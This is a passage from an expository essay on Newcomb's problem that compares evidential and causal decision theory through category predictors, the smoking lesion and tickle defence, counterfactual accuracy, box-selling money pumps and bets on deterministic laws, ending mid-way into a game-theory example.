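Suppose you know the categories, which one you are in, and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for each. In Category 2, your opaque box is full whatever you take. In Category 1, there is a 13.9% chance that it is full, also whatever you take. EDT now values the two acts like this:

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You know you are in Category 1 | $139,000 | $140,000 |
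| You know you are in Category 2 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The difference D is zero in both rows, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. Once your category is known, your choice gives no further evidence about the forecast. The predictor cannot tell one-boxers from two-boxers within a category, and its 77% accuracy comes entirely from the difference between the categories.

If you don't know your category, your choice is evidence about it. Of the 150 one-boxers, 110 are in Category 2, so if you one-box there is a 73.3% chance that you are too. The chance that your box is full is then

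0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770

Only 90 of the 850 two-boxers are in Category 2. If you two-box, the chance that your box is full is

0.106 × 1 + 0.894 × 0.139 = 0.230

so the forecast is right with probability 0.770 in this case as well. Condition (k) holds exactly, and EDT values one-boxing at about $770,000 and two-boxing at about $231,000. You could know every number in the example and still be in a proper Newcomb problem, provided that you had no evidence about your own category beyond the population shares. That is implausible for categories based on age or height. It is quite plausible for brain volume or a gene variant.

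*The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) describes a fictional game show that illustrates how a story can go wrong here. An oracle called Cassandra interviews the contestants and is right 99% of the time. The first contestant, a single working parent of three, takes only the opaque box and wins the million. The second is a graduate student in philosophy, whose classmates scoff at the first contestant's choice. Cassandra asks her only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The student reasons that the contents can't change now, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000.

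Viger and colleagues favour one-boxing, and Neal reads the story as mockery of philosophers who don't. But the student knows what Cassandra asked her and can hear which choice her classmates prefer, so she can work out before she decides that the box is almost certainly empty. Her own choice then gives her almost no further evidence about the box, so both EDT and CDT recommend taking the $1,000, which is the best she can do. The story therefore doesn't test EDT against CDT.

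Neal tries to repair the example by making the student new to philosophy, with a previous career in military intelligence, and having her classmates keep quiet. She then doesn't know what most philosophy students do, and if she thinks she is typical of them, her choice is evidence of theirs. But her unusual past gives her a reason to think she isn't typical. If Cassandra has made forecasts about 1,000 philosophy students, ten of them former intelligence officers, she could be wrong about all ten and still have a 99% record with philosophy students by being right about the other 990.

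In an intermediate case, you know your category and its share of the population but have little idea how often its members one-box. Your own choice is a sample of one from that category. If you start by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, your estimate is one half. Observing one member one-box, even if that member is you, raises it to two thirds, before you take R into account. A higher rate in your category makes it more likely that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for you.

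Neal works this through for R = 0.7. With two categories of equal size, your credence that the forecast is right is 0.700 whichever choice you make. Knowing that you are in the first category doesn't help, because nothing distinguishes it from the second. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, your credence is 0.717 if you are in the larger category and 0.631 if you are in the smaller one. Weighted by category size, these figures average 0.700, as they must if the record is accurate. If you don't know which category is larger and have no reason to favour either answer, your credence is again 0.700.

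Firm prior opinions can move your credence much further. In the most extreme case that Neal tabulates, you belong to the smaller category and expect both categories, especially the larger one, to two-box more often than not. Your credence that the forecast is right is then 0.769 if you one-box but only 0.287 if you two-box, which violates (k). EDT still recommends one-boxing, because the two credences add up to 1.056, above the required 1.001. The expected value is $769,000 for one-boxing and $714,000 for two-boxing.

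The example shows that (k) is much stronger than the condition for EDT and CDT to disagree. Neal wants (k) because it lets a player use the published R directly in EDT's calculations. If (k) fails, she has to work out her own credences, but they may well lead to the same choice.

### Things only you know

Nobody can list everything she knows about herself, and the predictor will have taken very little of it into account. Neal models this problem by sorting people a second way, into types that players know about and the predictor does not. For example, the two types might be people who have developed a headache while deliberating and people who have not.

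The predictor's figures average over these types. It may know that 60% of a category one-box without knowing that 75% of a common type do and none of a rare type do. Suppose there are two categories of equal size, and in each, 80% of people are of the common private type and 20% are of the rare one. You start with no opinion about how often any combination of category and type one-boxes, and then learn that R is 0.7. Your credence that the forecast about you is right should be 0.735 if you are of the common type and 0.562 if you are of the rare type, whichever choice you make. The record is a better guide to people of the common type because most of the people in it were of that type.

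Even at an accuracy of 0.562, EDT values one-boxing at $562,000 and two-boxing at $439,000. The rare player's evidence about the box is much weaker than the advertised accuracy suggests, but still far stronger than EDT requires to favor one-boxing.

Some private facts affect your credence in the forecast differently for each choice. You might think of an unusual argument for two-boxing and doubt that the predictor foresaw it would persuade you. This lowers your credence that the forecast is right if you two-box, but perhaps not your credence that it is right if you one-box. If the two-boxing credence fell from 0.7 to 0.4 and the one-boxing credence stayed at 0.7, their sum would be 1.1 and EDT would still favour one-boxing. EDT's advice would change only if the one-boxing credence also fell to 0.601 or lower.

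Neal regards private knowledge as the biggest threat to (k). He suggests that the predictor could keep its categories secret, or make them so narrow that traits which seem unusual to a player are common within her category. He concedes that whether real players could satisfy (k) is an empirical question, and argues only that such players are easy to imagine.

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference-class problem. You belong to many groups, and the predictor's accuracy may differ between them. The second contestant is a philosophy student, a former intelligence officer and a person who has just watched someone win a million dollars. The predictor's accuracy on any of these groups could serve as the estimate for her, and there may be no figure for people who belong to all three. Choosing the narrowest possible group doesn't help, because a sufficiently detailed description fits only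 her, which leaves no past predictions from which to calculate an accuracy.

Neal's method doesn't require you to choose a group. You start with a prior about how people of every category and type behave, then update on R, your own category and type, and your choice. But the result depends on the prior. If your prior treats all the categories and types alike, your credence is R. Otherwise it can differ widely from R, as the figure of 0.287 shows. Two sensible players with different priors could hear the same record and end with different credences about forecasts made in the same way, and the record alone wouldn't show that either of them is mistaken.

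If you know the probability with which you will one-box, a predictor's success with other people can be no guide to your own case. Suppose everyone chooses at random, half of them one-boxing with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can perfectly distinguish the two halves will forecast one-boxing for the first and two-boxing for the second, and it will be right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. If you have settled on 0.8, you can deduce that the forecast was one-boxing and that the box is full, so the forecast is certain to be right if you one-box and wrong if you two-box. An observer who looks only at the results would put R at 0.8, but you know that the box is full, so according to EDT you should take both.

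### How people respond to a record

*Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992) describes an experiment in which participants faced something very like a category predictor. A fictitious program from MIT had supposedly predicted their choices from their earlier answers, so the categories were in effect the possible patterns of answers. Most participants took one box.

The participants knew the program's track record and had some idea of its method, but they also knew privately why they had answered as they did. The experiment can't show whether they thought the record applied to them. Ahmed speculates that they thought the program detected whatever caused their initial inclinations. Someone who knew her own inclination would then know roughly what the program had forecast, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes, as it does when you know your category. Neal agrees that this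 would follow, but sees little reason to think the participants believed this about the program. He suspects that, with so little money at stake in a session of about 40 minutes, they had little reason to question the record or think for long.

Shafir and Tversky suggested another explanation for one-boxing, "quasi-magical" thinking, in which people act as though their choice could influence something already settled, without believing that it can. They used the term for a pattern they had found in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where some people cooperate when they don't know what the other player did but would defect if they knew, whichever choice the other had made. Their explanation assumes that one-boxing has no good justification, which defenders of EDT dispute.

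Two later experiments in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* show that the choice depends little on a predictor's record alone. Participants imagined a game show on which they could take or refuse $1,000. A machine had already put a million dollars in their bank account if it had forecast that they would refuse. In both experiments, the machine had made two million forecasts without a mistake. In the first, 84.8% of 99 participants refused the $1,000, the equivalent of one-boxing, but in the second, 66.3% of 92 took it.

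The second experiment differed from the first in three ways. It added a sentence explaining that the machine collects information about people before they arrive. It checked participants' understanding with four questions instead of two, adding two about what happens when the machine is wrong. And it recruited people through a different online service. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* attributes the difference in results mostly to the extra questions, which drew attention to whether the money is already there. That is plausible, but the three changes were made together, so the experiments cannot separate their effects. Each experiment also excluded more than 70% of the people recruited, mostly for failing checks of attention or understanding, and those who remained may not be typical.

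Participants also imagined waking up the next morning unable to remember their choice, and said which choice they would prefer to discover they had made. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to discover that they had taken the $1,000. Anyone who applied the machine's record to herself would conclude from this discovery that she had almost certainly missed out on a million dollars. Perhaps these participants didn't connect the record with their own case, or perhaps they were only standing by the answer they had just given.

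### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Philosophers have most closely examined the gap between a population's statistics and one person's evidence in a case without a predictor. In Ahmed's version, which Neal quotes, Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She believes that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a lesion tends to cause both. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than nonsmokers, and the same is true among people without it. Susan would rather smoke than not, whether or not she will get cancer.

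CDT recommends smoking, and Neal knows of nobody who disagrees. A simple application of EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking would be evidence that Susan has the lesion and will probably get cancer. Nozick's example of the man whose choice of career is evidence about his father has the same structure.

Defenders of EDT often reply with the "tickle defence". The lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a desire for cigarettes, and Susan can feel whether she has that desire, the "tickle". Once she has noticed it, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion. The invented figures below illustrate this for 200 people. Half of them have the lesion, and it affects smoking only through the desire.

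| | Smokers with the lesion | Non-smokers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| People with the desire | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| People without the desire | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Everyone | 73 of 90 (81%) | 27 of 110 (25%) |

An observer who knows only that Susan smokes should think it 81% likely that she has the lesion. Susan also knows whether she has the desire to smoke. If she has the desire, the probability of the lesion is 90% whether she smokes or not, so according to EDT she should smoke. Knowing her desire makes her choice uninformative about the lesion, just as knowing your category makes your choice uninformative about the prediction when the predictor uses categories.

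Neal finds the defence "perhaps too clever". He doubts that it explains why nearly everyone thinks Susan should smoke, and suspects that people reason causally and that the tickle is an afterthought. Ahmed objects instead that if Susan can feel the tickle, her act is no longer evidence of the lesion, so the case no longer sets EDT against CDT.

Eells and Richard Jeffrey, whose formula EDT uses, extended the defence to Newcomb's problem. Even if no special feeling reveals the forecast, a reflective person knows her own beliefs and desires, and philosophers call this knowledge a "metatickle". According to Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Eells assumed that whatever lets the predictor forecast a rational person's choice affects that choice only through her beliefs and desires, and that she believes this. Once she has taken stock of them, her choice gives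 her no further evidence about the common cause, and so none about the box. Eells concludes in *Rational Decision and Causality* that EDT and CDT give the same advice. In a later article with Elliott Sober, *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, he defended EDT using assumptions about rational deliberation instead of his earlier assumption about common causes.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms found a difficulty in this. He modelled deliberation as a process in which you keep revising your probability of two-boxing, raising it whenever two-boxing has the higher expected payoff under EDT and lowering it whenever one-boxing does. Following Eells and Jeffrey, he supposed that D, the difference your choice makes to the probability that the box is full, shrinks to zero as you become certain what you will do. With Newcomb's payoffs, the process can go like this:

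1. You start undecided. D is large, so one-boxing has the higher value and you become more inclined to one-box.
2. As you grow more certain that you will one-box, D shrinks.
3. When D reaches 0.001, the two acts have equal value and the process stops.
4. If you became any more certain, D would fall below 0.001 and two-boxing would have the higher value, which would push you back.

You end up nearly, but never completely, sure that you will one-box. If you had started out almost certain that you would two-box, D would have been below 0.001 from the start and you would have settled on two-boxing. So self-knowledge doesn't always lead EDT to the same choice as CDT.

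Huttegger thinks Skyrms's deliberator stops too early. At step 3 her choice is still correlated with the contents of the box, so she may have more to learn about her own attitudes, and he sees little sense in stopping just because the two acts are momentarily equal in value. In his model, D keeps shrinking as long as she reflects, however certain she is. When it eventually reaches zero, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, and she becomes certain that she will two-box, regardless of where she started. Huttegger calls the proposal modest, and he thinks the two theories still conflict when someone expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

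Huttegger's model works as a reply to Skyrms if reflection uncovers everything that connects a player's choice with the forecast. The model assumes that the player expects this, but she may have no good reason to when the predictor has measured her brain. However well she knows her beliefs and desires, her brain volume might also affect how she gets from them to a decision.

### When the lesion affects the decision rule

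Neal devised a version of the smoking case that works this way. People believed that smokers got cancer more often, but that smoking was not the cause. Everyone wanted to smoke, but much less than they wanted to avoid cancer. Some smoked and some abstained. Later research confirmed that smokers get cancer more often, while a trial that randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain found that smoking makes no difference. Interviews found no difference between smokers and non-smokers in their beliefs or desires. The remaining explanation is that a lesion causes cancer and also inclines people towards a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking.

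Everyone in this story wants to smoke, so that desire isn't evidence about who has the lesion. Your decision is the first evidence of whether you have it. EDT therefore seems to recommend abstaining, and CDT recommends smoking. An FDT agent would presumably smoke too, since no model of her decision helps determine whether she gets cancer.

Ahmed and Eells had both considered and rejected a lesion of this kind. Ahmed called the idea absurd because a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation, and CDT and EDT give those people the same advice. Neal grants this for Ahmed's case, but in Neal's story everyone knows about the correlation. Eells argued that a common cause could not affect which rule a rational person uses. Neal answers that this is true only of people who have made no mistake about decision theory, and decades of argument over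 Newcomb's problem show that careful people still make such mistakes. If every player were perfectly rational, they would all choose alike, and forecasting their choices would be trivial.

Neal leaves open whether EDT can avoid recommending abstention in some other way. A convinced evidential decision theorist may know which rule she uses, which would already be evidence that she doesn't have the lesion, so abstaining would add little. This reply works only to the extent that people know their own rules. Neal allows that people may use a rule unconsciously, and how a person behaves when she badly wants a cigarette may be better evidence of her rule than the theory she professes.

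Neal thinks you should smoke. He asks you to imagine noticing that people whose decisions seem rational to you get cancer more often than people whose decisions seem irrational, perhaps because some gene affects both reasoning and health. He argues that you wouldn't try to avoid cancer by deciding irrationally. A defender of EDT can object that this begs the question, because the theories disagree about whether smoking or abstaining is irrational.

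Neal's other argument imagines that you could pay a small sum for a medical test that shows whether you have the lesion, where the knowledge has no value in itself. Under CDT you shouldn't buy the test, since you should smoke whatever the result. Under EDT, Neal argues, you should buy it and then smoke whatever the result, even though you should have abstained without it. He finds this clearly irrational. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent would do the reverse and pay for a blindfold to avoid learning whether the million is there.

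## Whether the forecast would have been right had you chosen differently

A track record, however well it fits your own case, consists of forecasts about choices that people actually made. It doesn't show what the predictor would have forecast if one of those people had chosen differently. It therefore helps to separate three claims about a forecast:

- Actual match: the forecast agrees with what you do.
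- Accuracy by choice: the forecast probably agrees with your act given that you one-box, and probably agrees with it given that you two-box.
- Counterfactual accuracy: if you had made the other choice, the forecast would have been different too, and would still have been right.

Suppose a predictor goes only by birthplace and forecasts two-boxing for everyone born in Leeds because most people born there two-box. A woman from Leeds takes both boxes, so the forecast about her is right. If birthplace is a good guide to people's choices, the predictor will also be accurate across the whole country, both among people who take one box and among people who take two. But if she had taken one box, she would still have been born in Leeds, so the predictor would still have forecast two-boxing and been wrong.

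EDT considers only how accurate the predictor is among people who one-box and among people who two-box. If the woman from Leeds follows EDT and doesn't know how the predictor works, she can one-box while accepting that the forecast might have been the same whatever she did.

CDT uses different probabilities. *Counterfactual decision theory is causal decision theory* points out that philosophers have stated nearly every version of CDT in terms of what would happen if you acted in a certain way. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), the calculation for Newcomb's problem amounts to this:

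U(one-box) = $1,000,000 × P(the box would be full if you one-boxed)

U(two-box) = $1,000 + $1,000,000 × P(the box would be full if you two-boxed)

If you were sure that the forecast would have been right whichever option you chose, you would assign probability 1 to "the predictor would have forecast one-boxing if I one-boxed" and probability 0 to "the predictor would have forecast one-boxing if I two-boxed", and you would one-box. Causal decision theorists assign the same probability to both, because they assume that a free choice makes no difference to anything outside its future, and the forecast was made before the choice. Stalnaker concluded in 1972 that the probability that the predictor would have forecast one-boxing if you one-boxed is the probability that it did forecast one-boxing.

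### Letting the past vary with the act

In ordinary speech, people often say that the past would have been different if a later event had been different. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of someone obsessive about sleeping for eight hours, who says that if he had got up at six instead of eight, he would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual because the speaker reasons from a change in one event back to the earlier conditions that would have led to it.

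Terence Horgan defended one-boxing on this basis in "Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem" (1981). He argued that when you consider taking both boxes, the possibility that matters is one in which the predictor foresaw that you would. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who gave an early statement of CDT in 1978, had ruled this reading out. Suppose someone who hasn't decided yet says "If I were to one-box I would get a million" and "If I were to two-box I would get just a thousand". Gibbard and Harper hold that the sentence about the choice she won't make is false, even when the predictor is infallible, by which they mean that he always in fact predicts correctly.

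*Two-boxing is irrational* lets Gibbard and Harper have their reading and attacks the use they make of it:

1. Someone who has decided to two-box expects the opaque box to be empty.
2. He can't justify two-boxing as a way of getting more than nothing, since all his evidence is that one-boxing gets a million.
3. The only aim left to him is to get more than he would get if he one-boxed.
4. An aim that you can state only with a counterfactual justifies an act only if, together with your beliefs, it gives you some further aim that you can state without one.
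5. In this case it gives him no further aim.

Therefore, he can't justify two-boxing.

The example supporting step 4 is a businessman who wants to make more than his rival would have made in his place. He thinks the rival would have made $1 million, so he simply aims to make more than $1 million. That aim gives him a reason to refuse an easy deal worth $900,000, but no reason to prefer $3 million to $2 million.

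A two-boxer could resist step 3. He wants the $1,000 he can see, in addition to whatever the opaque box holds. He can state that aim without a counterfactual, and one-boxing won't achieve it. A one-boxer will answer that people care about their total winnings, not which box the money came from. But EDT and CDT disagree about whether to judge an act by the total you expect given that act or by what it adds to the money already there.

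FDT agents also treat the forecast as varying with their decision, but they base this on the dependence between two computations rather than on a reading of English conditionals.

### Changing the act or changing the agent

If you had chosen differently, the difference might have been in your act alone or also in how you decide. Arvid Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* separates these possibilities with structural equation models, which statisticians use to represent causes. Each variable has an equation that lists its direct causes. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, you delete its equation, set its value by hand and recalculate everything that depends on it.

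In Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem, the forecast depends on the agent's decision theory and on background facts such as age, sex and education, so changing only the act leaves the forecast as it was. Changing the decision theory may change the forecast too, because the predictor may have measured things that a person's way of deciding affects, such as eye movements, body language and neural activity.

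Sjölander then compares theories by the average winnings of a population that somebody has made to follow one of them. Let Δ be the probability of a two-boxing forecast if everyone followed CDT, minus the same probability if everyone followed EDT. He assumes that the agents' beliefs are correct and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to one-box. With the usual amounts of money,

average under CDT − average under EDT = $1,000 − $1,000,000 × Δ

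CDT therefore does better when Δ is below 0.001. A predictor that uses only age, sex and education has a Δ of zero, so CDT agents average $1,000 more than EDT agents. If the forecast depended entirely on the agent's decision theory, Δ would be 1 and EDT agents would average $999,000 more.

The threshold for Δ is 0.001, the same as for D in EDT, but D measures how strongly your act indicates the forecast, while Δ measures what a change of theory would cause. Two predictors could have the same accuracy on one-boxers and the same accuracy on two-boxers, yet very different values of Δ. Comparing Δ with the threshold is useful to a legislator or teacher deciding which theory to promote. A causal decision theorist can agree that people would get more money if they were taught EDT before the predictor examined them, and still recommend two-boxing once the forecast is settled.

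### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent misses a chance to become rich but doesn't lose money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a sale in which he loses money on average. A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller forecast what he would do and put $3 in each box she forecast he would not buy. Both believe her forecast is right with probability 0.75. The buyer has no way to randomise his choice. His profit or loss is as follows.

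| | Forecast: buys box 1 | Forecast: buys box 2 | Forecast: buys neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buys box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buys neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box he buys, there is a 25% chance that it contains money. On average he gets back 0.25 × $3, or 75 cents, for his dollar. EDT therefore recommends buying neither.

CDT doesn't condition on the purchase. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be the buyer's probabilities that she forecast box 1, box 2 and neither. Then

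P(money in box 1) = *p*₂ + *p*₀

P(money in box 2) = *p*₁ + *p*₀

These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Under CDT, the expected value of that box is at least $1.50, so CDT recommends buying it for $1, with an expected gain of at least 50 cents. Buyers who follow this advice lose 25 cents on average.

A CDT agent will pay a dollar for a box even though he can calculate that it contains 75 cents on average given that he buys it. *How does this allow extracting money from CDTheorists?* explains that CDT tells him to use his estimate of the contents before he takes his purchase into account. Being sure of what he will choose doesn't help him either. If he is sure that he will buy box 1, he should think there is at least a 75% chance that box 2 is full, so CDT tells him to buy box 2 instead. If he is sure that he will buy box 2, the same reasoning favours box 1. If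 he is sure that he will buy neither, he should think both are probably full, so CDT tells him to buy one. In each case he assumes that the forecast would have been the same had he chosen differently, which means denying that it is counterfactually accurate.

Oesterheld and Conitzer add a step that turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and holds the sale on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel it for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday, but he can predict that he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. If he follows CDT, he pays the 20 cents, though he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

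The seller needs very little skill at prediction, though causal decision theorists might reply that nobody could forecast a real CDT agent well enough. Suppose she puts $2.10 in the box she predicts the buyer won't choose, and she is right 55% of the time. CDT values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but buyers get back 94.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it lost. A buyer could protect himself by tossing an unpredictable coin, since he would then find money at least half the time. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the box that looks better, and the seller could announce that she will empty both boxes if she sees him toss one.

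Another reply is that the loss comes from a harmless change of perspective, like that of a CDT agent once the forecast is made or an EDT agent once she sees into transparent boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the CDT agent has by then lost her influence over the boxes, and the EDT agent has learned what is in them. Nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday, so the buyer pays only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

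A causalist's remaining option is to change the theory. Some have proposed that you choose only acts that still look best once you know you will choose them, but the sale offers no such act. A buyer who follows the plan he would have committed to on Monday saves the 20 cents, but following such a plan doesn't help him in a sale with a single decision. Oddly, it would also require you to one-box if you had decided whether to eat a peppermint the day before the predictor examined you, since you would have committed to one-boxing when you made that decision.

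The buyer does better with imprecise probabilities. He could consider several sets of probabilities, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each act by the set that makes it look worst. He would then buy neither box, but would still two-box in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the sale a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. It is a strong argument against choosing by a single unconditional estimate, but a weaker one for one-boxing. Two-boxing is better in every state of Newcomb's problem, but no act in the table above is better than the others in every state, so someone can refuse to buy and still accept dominance.

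### When you are certain that the forecast is right

Many people find two-boxing hardest to accept when the predictor can't be wrong. Jordan Howard Sobel discussed such cases in his 1988 article "Infallible Predictors". If you are certain that the forecast about you is right, two of the four outcomes in Newcomb's problem have probability zero: one-boxing and finding nothing, and two-boxing and getting $1,001,000. Dominance reasoning seems to rely on both for its comparisons. It is unclear why you should care that two-boxing beats one-boxing when the box is full if you are certain that nobody will two-box with a full box.

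Causalists answer that a result can have no chance of happening and still be what would have happened if you had acted differently. If you are certain that you will stay indoors, you give no probability to getting wet in the rain, but you can still know that you would get wet if you went out. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, shows how CDT separates what you expect to happen from what would happen if you acted otherwise. Your credences measure how likely you think each possible world is to be the actual one. A separate function gives, for each world, the world that would result if you performed a given act there, and you may give that resulting world no credence. If the box is full, you would have gained $1,001,000 by two-boxing, even though you are certain this won't happen. Dominance reasoning therefore holds on CDT's terms, but it fails if the predictor has counterfactual accuracy,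 because the box would have been empty had you two-boxed.

Gallow illustrates the causalist view with two boxes, Lefty and Righty. Each holds $100 if the predictor forecast that you would take Lefty, and $10 if he forecast Righty. You are certain that the forecast is right. An EDT agent values Lefty at $100 and Righty at $10, so they would pay up to $90 for the right to take Lefty. According to CDT, you have no reason to prefer either box, because both always contain the same amount.

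Almost everyone feels drawn to Lefty. Gallow thinks this comes from confusing control over what you believe with control over what is true. Leaning towards Lefty can make you confident that the boxes hold $100, but it can't put the money there. He suggests imagining a friend who can see inside. Whether she sees $100 in each box or $10 in each, she thinks you are paying $90 for something you could have had free. A one-boxer can object that she ignores the forecast, since the $100 she sees wouldn't have been there if you had been the sort of person to take Righty.

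Certainty about your own act causes a difficulty for EDT too. The usual definition gives no value to a probability conditional on an event of probability zero. In Hoang (2020), *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, the player must give every available act a nonzero probability, since otherwise she couldn't compare them. She can still be sure that the forecast is right, but not if she is also sure what it is, because she would then be sure of her act.

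### Does the choice cause the forecast?

If your choice caused the forecast, CDT itself would recommend one-boxing. "Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation" (J. H. Schmidt, 1998) describes such a case, set in a deterministic universe with a predictor who observes the player in minute physical detail.

*Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) presents a problem for causalists who reject backward causation. Alice may take $1,000 or pick one of a million closed boxes. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the box she expects Alice to pick. Suppose Alice picks box 3679 and finds the money. Unless she believes that causes can come after their effects, she can't consistently think that her choice put the money there, because the predictor had already done so. But if Alice follows CDT and has no idea which box is full, she must value each one at $1 and take the $1,000.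 This choice is much harder to defend by intuition than two-boxing, because she turns down a nearly certain $1 million for $1,000.

Gallow discusses an argument by a philosopher named Roberts that infers what causes what from what is rational. On Christmas Eve, two presents are under the tree, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a sticker to put on either present. An oracle who sees the future tells you that the present you put the sticker on will be the one with the toy. Roberts thinks that putting the sticker on your own present is a rational way to get the toy, and concludes that doing so causes Santa to have given you the toy.

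Gallow rejects both the conclusion and the premise. The story does involve backward causation, since later events cause the oracle to say what she says. But the causation runs from the present with the sticker to the oracle, not to Santa. The sticker gives you evidence about who has the toy but doesn't affect who has it, so CDT is indifferent about where you put it. Roberts's argument could persuade only someone who already thinks that the sticker is a means of getting the toy. Likewise, backward causation can settle whether to one-box in Newcomb's problem only if there is evidence for it other than the feeling that one-boxing is rational.

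### Betting on the laws of nature

A deterministic law of nature is like a perfect predictor because, together with a complete enough description of the distant past, it entails whether you will raise your hand a minute from now. Arif Ahmed used such laws to construct bets that are difficult for CDT, and Adam Elga turned the difficulty into a proof. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) explains the proof and defends CDT against it.

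Let L be a set of deterministic laws. You are 90% confident that they are the true laws. Let H be the claim that the universe began in one of the states from which, according to L, you would end up raising your hand. You may face either of two bets:

- The bet on the laws: if you raise your hand, you win a prize if L is true. If you keep it down, you win the same prize if L is false.
- The bet on the past: you get $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever you do, and an extra $1,000 if you keep your hand down.

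It seems obvious that you should raise your hand in the bet on the laws. The bet on the past is a Newcomb problem in which keeping your hand down corresponds to two-boxing, so a causal decision theorist should keep it down.

Nothing you do with your hand affects the laws or the distant past, so a causalist will want to give L a probability of 0.9, and H some fixed probability *h*, whichever act she supposes you perform. But if you raise your hand, L can be true only if H is, so *h* must be at least 0.9. If you keep it down, L and H can't both be true, so *h* can be at most 0.1.

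Elga's proof doesn't assume that these probabilities stay fixed. Write P₁ for probabilities on the supposition that you raise your hand and P₂ for probabilities on the supposition that you don't. If neither supposition allows a combination that L forbids, and two-boxing is right however small the extra payment, then

P₁(L) ≤ P₁(H) ≤ P₂(H) ≤ P₂(not L)

The first and last steps follow from what L forbids. The middle step must hold for two-boxing to be justified. But raising your hand in the bet on the laws is right only if P₁(L) is greater than P₂(not L), so no probabilities can justify both choices.

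The causalist seems to have to let either the laws or the past vary with her act. Suppose she holds the past fixed, so that if L is true, acting differently from how she is going to act would make it false. In the bet on the laws, raising her hand bets on L and keeping it down bets against L. If L is true and she is going to raise her hand, either act would win, because keeping it down would make L false. If L is true and she is going to keep it down, neither act would win, because raising it would make L false. If L is false, only keeping it down would win. Keeping it down is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so CDT would tell her to bet against laws of which she is 90% confident. If she instead holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary, she bets sensibly on the laws, but in the bet on the past she should raise her hand, which is one-boxing.

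Fusco answers that Elga's proof requires the same probabilities in both bets, and a CDT agent who starts with the same probabilities may end up with different ones. As the agent deliberates, she becomes more confident about which option she will choose, and so about what a good predictor has forecast. What she could win in each bet affects which option she leans toward.

In Fusco's illustration, you live in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she forecast that you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she forecast that you would go. You start out 75% confident that you will stay and that she forecast it. Under CDT, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75, so you become surer that you will stay, and you do. In a second problem, a different predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she forecast that you would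 stay, and $5 is waiting for you in Secaucus whatever she forecast. This is a Newcomb problem, so you go. You began both problems with the same probabilities and followed CDT throughout, but you ended with different probabilities, and no single set would justify both choices. If you faced both problems at once, their combined payoffs would form a third problem in which neither act dominates, and CDT would not be committed to either.

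Fusco's reply blocks the inference from Elga's algebra to the claim that a person can't sensibly make both choices. The reply alone doesn't settle what a causalist should hold fixed, because *h* already had to be both above 0.9 and below 0.1 before anyone offered her a bet.

Gallow's account of foreknowledge suggests a general rule that when you suppose you choose differently, you hold fixed everything causally independent of your choice. He supports it with a fair coin. A bet on heads costs $50 and pays $150, and an oracle has told you that the coin will land tails. Given only the 50% chance of heads, the bet is worth $25. Gallow also holds the result fixed, so the bet is a certain loss and under CDT you should refuse it. But if you apply his rule to both L and H, you have to suppose that the laws hold, that the universe began as H describes, and that you keep your hand down anyway, and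 no possible world is like that. A causalist who wants to keep both the laws and the past fixed must therefore either reason about an impossibility, which Elga's proof rules out, or accept that the laws or the past depend noncausally on her act.

### Games between players who foresee each other

Game theorists face the same choice when they analyse people who predict one another. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing her strategy while everyone else's stayed the same. This definition holds the other players' expectations of her fixed, as CDT holds the predictor's forecast fixed. In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014), players instead suppose that if they had acted differently, the others would have foreseen it and responded.

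In one of their examples, Peter can refuse to deal with Mary, which leaves both with 0, or trust her. If he trusts her, she can keep her side of the bargain, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. Standard reasoning starts from the last move. Mary would cheat, because 2 is more than 1, so Peter refuses and both get 0.

Fourny and colleagues reason by eliminating outcomes that the players couldn't foresee and still reach:

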